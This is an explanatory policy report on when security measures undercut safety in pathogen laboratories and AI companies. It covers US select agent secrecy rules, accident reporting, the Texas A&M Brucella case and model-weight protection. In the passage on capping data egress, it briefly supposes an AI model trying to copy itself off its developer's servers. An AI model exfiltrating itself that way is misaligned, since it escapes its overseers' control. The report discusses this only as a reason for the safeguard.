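# When security measures work against safety in high-containment laboratories and AI developers

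## Safety, security and what counts as a conflict between them

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and companies that build the most capable AI models must protect the public through both safety and security. Safety means preventing accidents, and security means preventing people from stealing, sabotaging or deliberately misusing what these organizations hold. Usually the same precaution serves both purposes. A locked freezer, for example, keeps out careless visitors as well as thieves. Occasionally, though, a measure that makes theft harder also makes an accident more likely, or prevents people who could learn from an accident from hearing about it.

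### Accidents and deliberate acts

Safety deals with accidents, such as a needle through a glove, a parcel of supposedly dead anthrax bacteria that turn out to be alive, or an AI model that does something harmful its makers never intended. Security deals with people who mean to do harm or steal, such as an employee who pockets a vial or a foreign intelligence service that copies a model. Gottron and Shea (2009), in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a report for the US Congress, make the same distinction for pathogens. They use "biosafety" for lowering the risk of unintentional infection or release, and "biosecurity" for securing pathogens against theft, unauthorised access and illegal use. *Hazard & Risk Communication in the Laboratory* (2012), a training guide from Sandia National Laboratories, says more briefly that biosafety means to "protect people from pathogens"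 and biosecurity means to "protect pathogens from people".

WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines an accident more broadly than this report does. It includes any unintended or negligent occurrence that results in harm, loss, theft or misuse. On that reading, a theft made possible by negligence is also an accident. This report instead classifies an incident by the intention of the person who caused it. A laboratory that mislays a vial has had an accident, but if someone steals the vial, that is a security breach, even if carelessness left the freezer open.

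### What the laboratories and the companies hold

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the standard US manual from the CDC and NIH, sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels by how much protection they give to staff, the environment and the surrounding community. High-containment laboratories are built to level 3 or 4, for work with pathogens that cause serious disease. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. They include the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and the toxin that causes botulism. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the US health and agriculture departments, registers and inspects the institutions that hold select agents.

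High containment and the select agent list overlap only partly. Work with the MERS coronavirus or drug-resistant tuberculosis requires a level 3 laboratory, but neither was a select agent when a White House committee reviewed the rules in the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015), because officials did not think either posed enough of a security concern. Conversely, some institutions registered to work with select agents have laboratories at level 2, which is below high containment. Edwin (2020), who ran the select agent division at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reported in the talk *Balancing Security and Transparency for Research Involving Biological Select Agents and Toxins* that of the 253 institutions registered in 2018, 79% had level 3 laboratories, 3% had level 4 and 30% had level 2.

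A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its equivalent of the freezer stock is a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it and without any restrictions the developer placed on its use. Stealing weights is fairly similar to stealing a pathogen in this respect. A thief needs only a trace of a bacterium, because it grows, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

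### How the security duties arrived

Congress first regulated select agents in 1996, in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. Edwin lists several events as leading to the law, including the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the case, a few weeks later, of Larry Wayne Harris, who had ordered plague bacteria. The Act required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer between laboratories. It did not regulate possession, so a laboratory that already had plague bacteria could keep them.

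In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and US senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred several classes of "restricted person" from possessing select agents, and then with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The 2002 law extended federal control to the possession and use of these agents, called for security measures on top of the biosafety measures, and forbade federal agencies to release much of what laboratories told them. Institutions had to register and write a security plan, and anyone wanting access to the agents had to pass a security risk assessment, which checked their details and fingerprints against FBI databases. According to Gottron and Shea, about 200 institutions gave away or destroyed their stocks rather than register.

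The National Science and Technology Council's committee noted that neither law was originally meant to regulate safety. But the rules written under them require a biosafety plan, which inspectors check. Several of the scientists and administrators who gave the committee their views valued this, because they thought inspection had made laboratories more careful and that this would not have happened otherwise. In 2015 a laboratory working with MERS and no select agents had no comparable federal regulator of its biosafety. The security programme is therefore also the main way the federal government inspects these laboratories for safety, and anyone who wants to loosen its security rules has to take care to keep the inspections.

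Protection of model weights came later, and more through company policy than through statute. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy that tied stricter security to more capable models. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed five levels of protection for weights, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also began applying a stricter security standard, which included a limit on how fast data could leave its servers.

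### When a security measure counts as a conflict

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security*, a survey of engineering methods, sorts the interactions between safety and security into four types: one aim may depend on the other, each may reinforce the other, they may be independent, or they may be antagonistic. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022), a later paper on accident diagrams, uses the same four types and calls requirements antagonistic when, taken jointly, they lead to "conflicting situations". This definition is too loose to be much help, because it would include a dispute over the budget.

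The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) uses the example of a door. Locking it keeps attackers out but traps people inside during a fire. The survey also explains why analysts can miss this kind of conflict, which it calls antagonism. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the smaller failures that cause it, and an attack tree does the same for an attack. In their standard form, both diagrams only combine events that happen. Showing antagonism also requires a "not", because the same fact (the door is unlocked) makes one disaster more likely and the other less likely. A safety team and a security team could therefore each draw a correct tree without either tree showing the conflict.

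A stricter definition follows from the example of the door. A security measure conflicts with safety when it lowers the risk of theft or misuse and, by the same mechanism, raises the risk of an accident or hides accidents that happen. The definition includes hiding accidents because a laboratory that never hears of another's accident is more likely to repeat it. "By the same mechanism" means that the feature that stops the thief also causes the safety problem, so carrying out the measure more competently would not be enough alone to remove the problem.

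Many complaints about security don't describe a conflict with safety. The most common are about cost and delay. Institutions told the National Science and Technology Council's committee that the rules consumed staff time, that slow approvals made researchers miss grant deadlines, and that some manufacturers had stopped making veterinary vaccines. These losses are real, and some harm health, but none involves an accident. Cost creates a conflict with safety only if it changes who does the dangerous work or how carefully they do it. Many of the same people also said that students and established researchers were leaving the field, but the committee noted that they had supplied no data.

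The definition also excludes secrecy that protects an institution from embarrassment or guards a trade secret from competitors. Such secrecy may hide accidents, but it does nothing to prevent misuse, so it has no security benefit to weigh against the harm. In practice it is hard to distinguish from secrecy meant for security, because an official who withholds a report to avoid bad press can claim to be preventing theft. The committee judged that withholding information about select agent research and incidents has, in most cases, "negligible security value", since the researchers publish their work and name their institutions. It made an exception for some work, such as studies that characterise biological threats, where publication could help an attacker.

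Most measures probably serve both aims. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives the example of a reactor's containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual* describes biosafety and biosecurity measures as usually complementary, and lists entry controls, transfer records, training and emergency planning as common to both.

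### Four cases

*Don't Lock in Fire Code Violations* (2005), published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says that security staff have to keep intruders out and fire-safety staff have to make sure that occupants can leave quickly. An exit door that nobody can open from either side puts these duties in full conflict. But the published fire codes all permit a lock against entry from outside, and a door with such a lock can still open freely from within. The main US fire-safety code requires that people be able to get out without keys, tools, special knowledge or effort, according to *Locked Doors*, a post by ANSI, the American standards body.

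A door that is locked from the outside but opens freely from the inside keeps burglars out without trapping anyone in a fire. The conflict remains for insiders, because someone carrying out a vial can leave as easily as someone fleeing a fire. The standard historical example of this conflict with insider security is the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911 in New York, which killed 146 garment workers. By the usual account, the owners had locked a door so that workers would leave by a single exit, where a guard could check their bags. An alarm on the door reduces the conflict because it lets everyone out and records that someone left, but it does not prevent the theft.

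The sign on a laboratory door normally names the agent and its hazards, lists the precautions to take and gives the investigator's contact details. UNC-Chapel Hill uses it as the example of biosecurity practice conflicting with biosafety practice, and it fits the definition because a thief can read the same warning as a cleaner. The size of the conflict depends partly on how much the thief learns. If the laboratory's published papers already name the agent, the thief learns little more from the sign than the room number.

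The other is how much protection the sign gives. Sandia National Laboratories teaches that many laboratory infections have happened because laboratories failed to identify known hazards to everyone with access. The cases in its guide illustrate a different problem, however. In Singapore in 2003, a student working on West Nile virus caught SARS because the SARS virus had contaminated his cultures without anyone knowing. A door sign listing the agents known to be in use for that experiment would not have warned him. His case is good evidence for assuming that material is dangerous until shown otherwise, but weaker evidence about the value of door signs.

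Laboratories can also easily reduce the conflict by posting the agent's name behind the first locked door, where only people already admitted can read it, and leaving the precautions and a telephone number outside. Where no law requires a biosecurity programme, UNC-Chapel Hill would put the health and safety of staff and surroundings ahead of biosecurity.

Laboratories must account for each container of select agent. Many objected to the National Science and Technology Council's committee that this made no sense for organisms that reproduce, because anyone could take an unnoticeably small amount from a vial and grow as much as they liked without changing the count. A wrong count would most likely be due to bad bookkeeping. The committee agreed that an inventory can neither confirm a theft nor rule one out, but kept the requirement because an institution ought to know what it stores and where.

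The inventory therefore does not create a conflict between safety and security. Its security benefit is small, except for toxins, which do not reproduce, so a missing quantity is informative. The committee's worry was that inspectors might have samples thawed to measure them and so ruin them, which would be a waste but not an accident. If anything, the inventory is a safety measure introduced under a security law. Edwin reported that no registered institution had reported a theft since 2003, and that the eight losses reported in 2018 had all turned out to be accounting errors or inadvertent destruction. This record is consistent with there having been no thefts, but also with someone having taken a trace and left the vial, which an inventory would not detect.

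A cap on how fast data can leave a server makes model weights harder to steal because they are large files. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to move, which gives a security team time to notice, while an ordinary message passes almost at once. For most staff the cap is a delay at worst. It may also serve safety, since it would slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, which counts as an accident here because no person intended it. The cap conflicts with safety only where safety work depends on moving data in bulk, for instance when researchers need large recordings of a model's internal workings on a machine outside the protected network. It would slow those recordings just as it slows stolen weights unless someone builds an exception, which a thief could then look for.

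### The four routes

Conflicts that meet the definition arise in laboratories and AI companies in four ways, the most familiar of which involves reporting. A rule that hides the location of pathogens or the weaknesses of a system from thieves can also hide an accident from the public and from other institutions that run the same risk. Security can also limit outside review. Each inspector or third-party evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practice) adds people who could leak or steal, so the institution has reason to admit fewer of them or show them less.

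Security vetting affects safety by changing who does the work. Vetting that excludes a dangerous person also excludes or discourages some capable ones, and if the people who remain are fewer, more tired or less experienced, the work becomes more hazardous. Finally, compartmentalization restricts each person to the information their own task is judged to need. This limits what any one spy can steal, but it also prevents an engineer in another compartment from seeing a danger they would have recognised immediately.

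## What the select agent law keeps secret, and from whom

The 2002 law that extended federal control to the possession of select agents also limits what the public can find out about the laboratories that hold them. The limit is in 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), part of a section titled *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. One ground for refusing a request is that another statute requires the agency to withhold the record, and subsection (h) is such a statute. Congress backdated it to April 1996, when the first select agent law took effect, so it also covers the transfer papers that laboratories sent in before the anthrax letters.

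### What federal agencies must withhold

Subsection (h) lists five kinds of record. Agencies must withhold all the paperwork that laboratories submit to register or to transfer an agent, and any information drawn from it that would reveal a particular laboratory's identity, location or agents. They must also withhold the national database, which records the name and location of every registered holder, the agents each one has, and details of the strains, including their source. The same rule covers any other compilation of this information that reveals details about individual sites. In other documents, agencies must remove the parts that describe how a particular site or shipment is guarded.

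The fourth category covers accident reports. When a registered laboratory notifies the government of a release, theft or loss, agencies must withhold "any notification" of it. They do not have to decide whether the notice would help a thief, and the law does not provide for releasing it with the laboratory's name blacked out.

For inspection reports, subsection (h) lets an agency withhold only the parts that identify the laboratory, its location or its agents, and only if the agency determines that publishing them would endanger public health or safety. The law therefore gives officials more freedom to release an inspector's criticism of a laboratory than the laboratory's own account of a spill. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because other laboratories could still learn what went wrong from a notice with the name removed.

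The best argument for withholding the whole notice is that readers may still be able to identify the laboratory after its name is removed. By Edwin's figures for 2018, only about eight of the 253 registered institutions had a level 4 laboratory. A notice about a torn pressure suit, which workers wear only at that level, would narrow the possibilities to those eight, and a date or the name of a virus might reveal which one it was. But most registered institutions work at level 3, where a torn glove could have happened at any of about two hundred places.

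The records the government releases show the difference between the two rules. In 2022 Judicial Watch, a conservative American group that sues for government records, asked the agriculture department for its files on select agent accidents and enforcement. It received 25 redacted pages, which it described in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses and Violations at U.S. Biosafety Laboratories*. One letter from 2021 suspended a laboratory's registration after an inspection. The laboratory's name was blacked out, but the letter listed the areas in which it had failed, including biosafety, security, training and incident response. Another letter suspended a laboratory that had repeatedly reported discrepancies in its inventory, and the details of each incident were blacked out as well.

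### Who may still disclose

The rule applies only to federal agencies. It names the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation. It also covers any federal agency that receives the protected information from them, runs a registered laboratory, or funds select agent work and receives the information from the laboratory it funds.

Subsection (h) does not let these agencies withhold information from Congress, or from anyone entitled to it under another federal law or a treaty. Their ordinary disclosure duties also still cover general security policies and summary statistics. But the usual grounds for refusing a request remain, so an agency that cannot show that releasing an inspection report would be dangerous may withhold part of it for another reason.

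The select agent law does not restrict what a university or company says about its own agents and accidents. The National Science and Technology Council's committee read the law as leaving government laboratories equally free, because it restricts only how agencies answer Freedom of Information Act requests.

State universities and state health laboratories may have to release their records, because they come under their own states' open-records laws and, as the committee noted, the federal rule doesn't protect them from requests made under those laws. So a resident might be able to get an accident report from a state university but be refused an identical report about a private one. Edwin reported that, of the institutions registered in 2018, 15% belonged to the federal government, 29% to other governments and 33% to the academic sector, which includes state universities. The committee wanted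 more consistent rules. It suggested that the federal government could either relax its own protections or try to extend them to the states, but noted that the Constitution limits its power to direct state governments.

### The case for secrecy and the committee's reply

Scientific papers already name some of the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. A complete national list, combined with inspection reports, would still help a thief, who needs only one source and would presumably choose the laboratory with the weakest security.

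Facts that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. One document might name a technician, another the building where the freezers are, and a third the week when a shipment is due. The Federal Select Agent Program has generally withheld the names of people who work with the agents, the rooms where laboratories keep them, and site-specific information from forms and inspections. Edwin said the aim was to publish as much as possible without raising security concerns. The programme reports totals so that nobody can trace a figure back to one laboratory.

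The White House asked for a review of the select agent rules after accidents at government laboratories in 2014. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council held two listening sessions, in February and March 2015, which about 55 people attended in person or by telephone. It also invited written comments for three weeks and received 43 submissions from 63 respondents. The committee sorted all the comments by topic, compared them with earlier reviews and wrote its own recommendations.

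The committee judged that secrecy usually has negligible security value, because so much is already public. It did not count how many registered laboratories an outsider could identify, or test what someone could learn by combining public sources.

The argument also applies better to some holders than to others. University scientists publish their work, but the committee also heard from clinical and food-industry laboratories that keep select agents only to check that their tests work. These laboratories have much less reason to disclose what they hold, so a thief could learn something new from a published register that listed them.

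Most of the committee's sources work under the rules or for the government. Of the 55 people at the sessions, 22 were federal employees from outside the committee and 11 came from universities. Few were there as neighbours of a laboratory. The sessions still produced a call for greater disclosure of everything except physical security, even though laboratories have their own reasons to keep accidents quiet.

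The committee thought that secrecy might be needed not only for studies of biological threats but also for analyses of vulnerability to the release of an organism into the environment, and for some research with legitimate uses whose results could be misused. An ordinary accident report fits none of these categories. The committee recommended that federal laboratories be as open as feasible about the agents they use and the incidents they have.

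### What the public gets instead

The committee recommended that the programme publish combined figures on laboratory incidents every year. Eight months later, in June 2016, the programme released its first annual report, which covered 2015. According to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016), the aim was to improve public understanding of these laboratories and of how the government oversees them.

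The Federal Select Agent Program published its tenth report, covering 2024, in September 2025. It counted 230 registered institutions and 196 inspections. One institution entered a voluntary programme to correct serious or recurring problems, and none lost its registration or had it suspended. The Federal Select Agent Program also notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation. The report's summary of compliance actions does not name the institutions involved.

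The programme was still publishing reports in 2026. In June it released a separate summary of how quickly it sent inspection reports to laboratories during 2025. The list in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* included no annual report for 2025 as of July 2026, but eight of the ten earlier editions had come out between September and December, so the gap did not mean that the series had stopped.

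Laboratory managers can use combined accident figures to improve safety without knowing where any of the accidents happened. The law also requires a yearly report to Congress on thefts, losses and releases. Judicial Watch obtained the reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the last of which is the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021). In these reports a release includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. The most common cause of releases in all three years was handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar protective equipment, which accounted for 138 of 193 releases in 2018, 140 of 219 in 2019 and 92 of 158 in 2020.

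Totals can also mislead. Only 66 of the 193 releases in 2018 came from registered laboratories. The other 127 came from unregistered places, presumably in many cases diagnostic laboratories that had found the organism in a patient's sample. The law exempts such laboratories from registration if they report what they find and then transfer or destroy it as the rules require. Someone who saw only the total would think registered laboratories had about three times as many releases as they reported.

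The figures also cannot show whether accidents are concentrated in a few places. Sixty-six releases spread over 250 institutions would suggest that accidents are an ordinary part of the work. If twenty came from one laboratory, it would have a serious problem, and probably only the laboratory and the programme would know.

Some laboratories have chosen to disclose more. The committee reported in 2015 that the high-containment laboratories at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland, and in Galveston, Texas, had begun posting all their incidents on public websites. Galveston National Laboratory listed possible exposures back to 2002, naming the agent and describing what had happened. Readers could see whether the same mistake kept recurring in one place. Because the lists were voluntary, either site could stop posting or leave out an embarrassing case without breaking the select agent law.

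Inspection records can discourage laboratories from volunteering more information. Laboratories told the committee that inspectors gave a typing error the same weight as a serious safety breach, which made it hard to show neighbours a compliance record without alarming them. The committee proposed classifying findings as administrative, important or critical. It also said that laboratories will be more willing to disclose incidents if the public understands that several layers of protection separate a pathogen from the outside world, and that the failure of one layer need not endanger anyone outside.

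Other laboratories can learn from each other privately. Since 2017 the programme has supported an independent forum run by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, where staff of regulated laboratories can exchange practices online and at a yearly workshop. They may still say little there about their own accidents, and the next section explains what makes laboratories reluctant to report.

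### What neighbours, responders and health officials can learn

State health officials know the most. Edwin said the programme had set up a process to give them the current list of registered institutions in their state so that they could prepare for an emergency. The secrecy rule does not bind a state agency that receives the list, so the state's own records law determines whether a resident could get it.

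A laboratory must promptly notify the federal government of a release outside its containment area that meets the government's criteria. If federal officials find that the release threatens public health or safety, they must notify the relevant state and local health authorities and, "if necessary", other people, including the public. If they judge the release harmless, this provision does not require them to tell the county health department.

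A laboratory must promptly report any theft or loss to the appropriate federal, state and local law enforcement agencies. The section does not require similar reports to fire and ambulance crews, but it does not stop a laboratory from telling them what is in the building. The programme's inspectors also check the laboratory's plan for responding to incidents.

Congress receives more information than the public does. Since a 2022 amendment, the health department has had to notify two congressional committees within 72 hours of learning of a release, loss or theft at a federal laboratory. The notice must name the laboratory and describe the circumstances without compromising national security, and an update on the response must follow within 14 days. For other laboratories, Congress receives only the yearly report on the number and nature of incidents, unless it asks for more.

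People who live near a laboratory can read its scientists' papers and whatever it chooses to post. If the laboratory belongs to a state, they can also request its records. If it is private or federal, they can ask a federal agency, but the agency cannot release the accident notices under the Freedom of Information Act. The programme itself states that no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That may well be true, and Congress could demand the notices to check, but most people who live near these laboratories have no legal way to do so.

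## Why laboratory accidents go unreported

The accident notices that federal agencies must keep from the public come from the laboratories themselves. Inspectors are rarely present when a glove tears, so the government depends on the people who had the accident to report it. One argument against the secrecy rule is that it discourages reporting. Laboratories have failed to report accidents, but there is little evidence that secrecy was the reason, and in some circumstances secrecy could make them more willing to report.

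### The duty to report

A laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release of a select agent must notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately, which means within 24 hours, by telephone, fax or email. The notice gives the agent, the estimated quantity, and the time and place of the incident. For a release, it also gives the number of people who may have been exposed and what the laboratory has done about it. *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) describes this procedure. It was published by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), who audits the department and can fine laboratories.

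Within seven days the laboratory must also send a longer account on APHIS/CDC Form 3, with supporting documents such as access logs. It must do both even if it isn't sure that anything happened. The programme then decides whether the event counts. If it does, the programme looks for the causes, may send inspectors, and tells the laboratory in writing what it should change. The file stays open until the laboratory shows that it has dealt with the problem.

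A laboratory that breaks the rules can have its registration suspended or revoked, which stops its work with select agents. The programme can also refer it to the inspector general for a fine. In 2009, the maximum was $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, according to *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office.

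The Federal Select Agent Program usually tries warning letters and correction plans first. It reports that since 2015 it has referred between zero and seven institutions a year to the offices that can seek fines. The only referral in 2024 concerned inventory and records.

Admitting an accident can also bring penalties. In September 2017 CDC published the circumstances in which a theft, loss or release could itself lead to action against a laboratory, depending partly on how serious the incident was. CDC says that a report doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but a laboratory that reports a spill may be giving the regulator evidence that it broke a safety rule.

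The duty to report accidents covers only agents on the list, and for other agents no overarching federal law backs biosafety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

### What the reports count

Between 2004 and 2010, the CDC received 727 reports of thefts, losses or releases. None was a theft, and only one of 3,412 transfers between laboratories ended in a confirmed loss during shipment. The reports included eleven infections that workers caught in the laboratory.

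*Hundreds of Bioterror Lab Mishaps Cloaked in Secrecy* (Young, 2014) counts more than 1,100 incidents from 2008 to 2012, using government reports obtained by USA TODAY. Workers received medical evaluation or treatment in more than half of them. Investigators confirmed infection or illness among workers in five incidents, and all of those workers recovered. In another case, a cow in a healthy herd caught brucellosis from a neighbouring research facility that had broken federal rules. Regulators suspended the research and ordered a fine of $425,000.

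In 2018 laboratories reported 185 incidents in which workers were exposed to an agent, and none led to illness, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. For 2020, HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) records 13 losses and one worker who fell ill.

The latest annual report, for 2024, lists nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. The programme agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the releases carried little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 exposed workers. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill. Of those people, 876 worked at unregistered sites, which probably have less reason to hide an exposure because they can blame it on an unexpected sample.

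Releases reported by registered laboratories rose from 66 in 2018 to 83 in 2024, although the number of registered institutions fell from 253 to 230. That could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. CDC attributed an earlier rise to laboratories becoming more aware of the rules. A fall could likewise have meant either fewer accidents or less honest reporting.

Illnesses are harder to hide than spills, because a sick worker usually sees a doctor. They also reveal accidents that nobody noticed at the time. According to one of the yearly reports to Congress in CDC (2017), laboratories reported 46 possible releases, and illness in seven workers confirmed five of them. But a doctor who doesn't know what a patient works with can easily miss the connection, as happened in Texas.

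### The infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. These bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock that in people begins like flu and can spread to the nervous system. She had a doctorate in microbiology and long experience with tuberculosis, and she knew how to run the aerosol chamber. But she was not authorised to work with *Brucella*, and the university had not trained her in its dangers.

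GAO found that she caught the infection on 9 February while cleaning the chamber after the experiment. Nobody noticed, including the federal inspectors who made a routine visit 13 days later. The university had not told the programme about the aerosol work, so the inspectors had no reason to check the training or risk assessment for it.

The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure. Her doctor, who had no information about the agents in her laboratory, thought she had flu. When her symptoms persisted, a specialist found an unidentified microorganism in her blood, and she remembered the experiment. The state's public health laboratory confirmed *Brucella* on 16 April, 66 days after the exposure. By then she was seriously ill. She told the university, which should have notified the programme immediately but did not.

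About a year later, an independent watchdog group discovered that the university had not reported the infection. The group was reading papers on another subject that it had obtained under the Texas freedom of information law. The university notified the programme only after this discovery, and on 20 April 2007 the programme ordered it to stop work with *Brucella*.

Inspectors also found that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those results either. On 30 June the programme suspended all of the university's select agent work. In August it published a long list of violations, including infections and exposures that the university had reported late or not at all. The university and the inspector general disagreed about the number of violations, but in February 2008 the university agreed to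 pay $1 million, more than any institution had paid under the programme.

The case shows that public access to records can expose a concealed accident. An outside group discovered what federal inspectors had missed, although the inspectors had far greater powers to investigate. The group could do this because Texas A&M, as a state university, was subject to the state's public records law.

The case is weaker evidence that the threat of exposure makes laboratories report accidents. The Texas records law applied throughout, yet the university did not report the accident for a year. Its officials may have thought nobody would look, or may not have considered the risk of exposure at all.

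### What the argument against secrecy assumes

The claim that secrecy discourages reporting relies on four assumptions. The laboratory must know that it has had an accident. It must weigh the consequences of admitting the accident against the risk of being caught hiding it. Secrecy must make being caught less likely. And that lower risk must matter more to the laboratory than the assurance that an accident it admits will stay out of the newspapers.

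Laboratories often don't know that an accident has happened. According to GAO's summary of the US biosafety manual, the events behind most laboratory infections often go unrecognised until somebody becomes ill. A laboratory can't report what it hasn't noticed, whether accidents are publicised or kept secret, though secrecy might make it less able to recognise a kind of accident that has already happened at another laboratory.

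Reporting an accident depends on several people. A technician decides whether to tell a supervisor, the supervisor decides whether to tell the safety office, and an official decides whether to tell the government. GAO lists these layers among the barriers to reporting, along with embarrassment and fear of punishment. A technician who is afraid of losing a job cares mostly about what the supervisor will do. The university's lawyers may care whether the public can obtain Form 3 from a federal agency, but the technician probably cares much less.

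The assumption that secrecy makes discovery less likely is the least obvious of the four. The rule withholds the notices that laboratories send in. A laboratory that hides an accident sends no notice, so secrecy can protect it only indirectly. If all notices were public, a former employee who knew about an infection could check whether the laboratory had reported it, and journalists could see which institutions to ask. But even if Congress repealed the rule, a private institution's internal papers would stay closed, and papers of that kind exposed Texas A&M.

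When the programme published its first annual report, WKYC, a Cleveland television station, carried a critic's complaint that withholding the laboratories' names made the report "basically useless" to communities trying to judge the safety of nearby laboratories. This is a good argument for naming laboratories that report accidents, but naming them could make them less willing to report the next one. GAO reports suggestions that institutions avoid reporting because they fear bad publicity or scrutiny from the agencies that fund them, and withholding their names removes some of that fear.

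### A simple model of the choice

A simple model shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose a laboratory reports an accident only if *A* < *p* × *C*, where *A* is the harm to the laboratory from admitting the accident, *p* is the chance of discovery if it hides the accident, and *C* is the harm to the laboratory from being caught. The product *p* × *C* is the average harm to the laboratory from hiding the accident.

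In this example, a laboratory that admits an accident to the regulator loses 50 points through paperwork, inspections and possible penalties. If accident notices are public, the publicity adds another 100, for a total of 150. A laboratory caught hiding an accident loses 500. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | Cost of admitting | What the laboratory does |
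|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices public, outsiders often find out | 0.4 | 200 | 150 | Reports |
| Notices secret, outsiders rarely find out | 0.05 | 25 | 50 | Hides |
| Notices public, secrecy would not affect discovery | 0.2 | 100 | 150 | Hides |
| Notices secret, same chance of discovery | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | Reports |

In the first two rows, secrecy causes the laboratory to hide the accident because it reduces the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.05. In the last two rows, the chance of discovery is 0.2 with or without secrecy. Secrecy then only spares the laboratory the publicity, so the laboratory reports an accident it would otherwise have hidden.

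With these costs, a laboratory reports an accident under openness if the chance of discovery is above 0.3, and under secrecy if the chance is above 0.1. Secrecy therefore reduces reporting only if it lowers the chance from above 0.3 to below 0.1. If it lowers the chance from 0.4 to 0.15, for example, the laboratory reports in both cases.

Secrecy might also keep the scandal quiet when a laboratory is caught hiding an accident, which would reduce the laboratory's loss. Suppose the loss falls from 500 to 400. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding the accident would be 80. That is still more than the loss of 50 from admitting it, so the laboratory would still report.

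Nobody has measured the chance of discovery, but it may be low with or without secrecy. Inspectors visited Texas A&M 13 days after the infection and found nothing. The inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments run confidential lines where anyone can report concerns about select agents. They have received at most five reports a year since 2015, although about 8,900 people had approved access to the agents at the end of 2024. There may be little to report, or few people may know about the lines.

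If the chance of discovery is 0.05 with or without secrecy, the laboratory in the model always hides its accident, so repealing the secrecy rule would change nothing. The government would have to increase the loss from being caught or reduce the loss from admitting the accident. A laboratory that would lose 2,000 if caught would report under secrecy, because hiding would lose it 100 on average. A laboratory that would lose 500 if caught would also report if it lost only 10 by admitting the accident. Reducing the loss from admitting seems more promising, because harsher fines for concealment also discourage a laboratory that has already delayed its report from coming forward, since it would have to explain the delay.

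### Protecting the person who reports

Aviation has used this second approach for decades, and GAO mentions it as a possible model for laboratories. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and adds the reports to a public, searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

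The aviation reporting system publishes accounts of mistakes without naming the people who made them, so pilots are protected from punishment and others can learn from what went wrong. The select agent rule gives the regulator the laboratory's name and keeps the whole notice from the public. This protects the laboratory from its neighbours and journalists, but not from the regulator, which can punish it. A technician who drops a vial has no protection from the employer or the regulator, and other laboratories cannot read the account.

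In the model's terms, aviation reduces the penalty for admitting a mistake without making mistakes easier to hide. Controllers can see on radar that an aircraft was at the wrong height even if the pilot doesn't report it. "Confidential reporting" can mean withholding the reporter's name or keeping the institution's accident secret. Withholding the name could increase reporting even if the programme published every account, but keeping the accident secret increases reporting only if publicity was what deterred the institution from reporting.

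Laboratories could not simply replace Form 3 with the aviation system. The programme needs to know where an exposure happened so that it can check that workers are getting treatment, and where a vial went missing in case it was stolen. GAO's experts agreed that some form of personal anonymity would encourage reporting. Pilots usually know when they have flown at the wrong height, but GAO points out that a laboratory worker may not know that an exposure has happened, or whether it is serious enough to report.

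Reports from the few level 4 laboratories would also be hard to keep anonymous, but a separate system for near misses could still work at level 3. The existing confidential lines are for raising concerns with inspectors general, one of whom can fine the laboratory, so a worker has little reason to use them to confess a mistake.

### What is known about under-reporting

HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 registered institutions had reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 to 2015. CDC worried that some of them were not reporting incidents and might be more dangerous than institutions that reported regularly. It asked OIG to find out what laboratories thought about reporting.

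The inspector general surveyed 22 institutions in 2017, chosen to include different types and sizes, and received usable answers from 21. Fourteen had reported at least one incident since registering, and seven said they had never had one to report. Inspectors had not cited any of the seven for failing to report, and the inspector general found no evidence of under-reporting at any of the 21.

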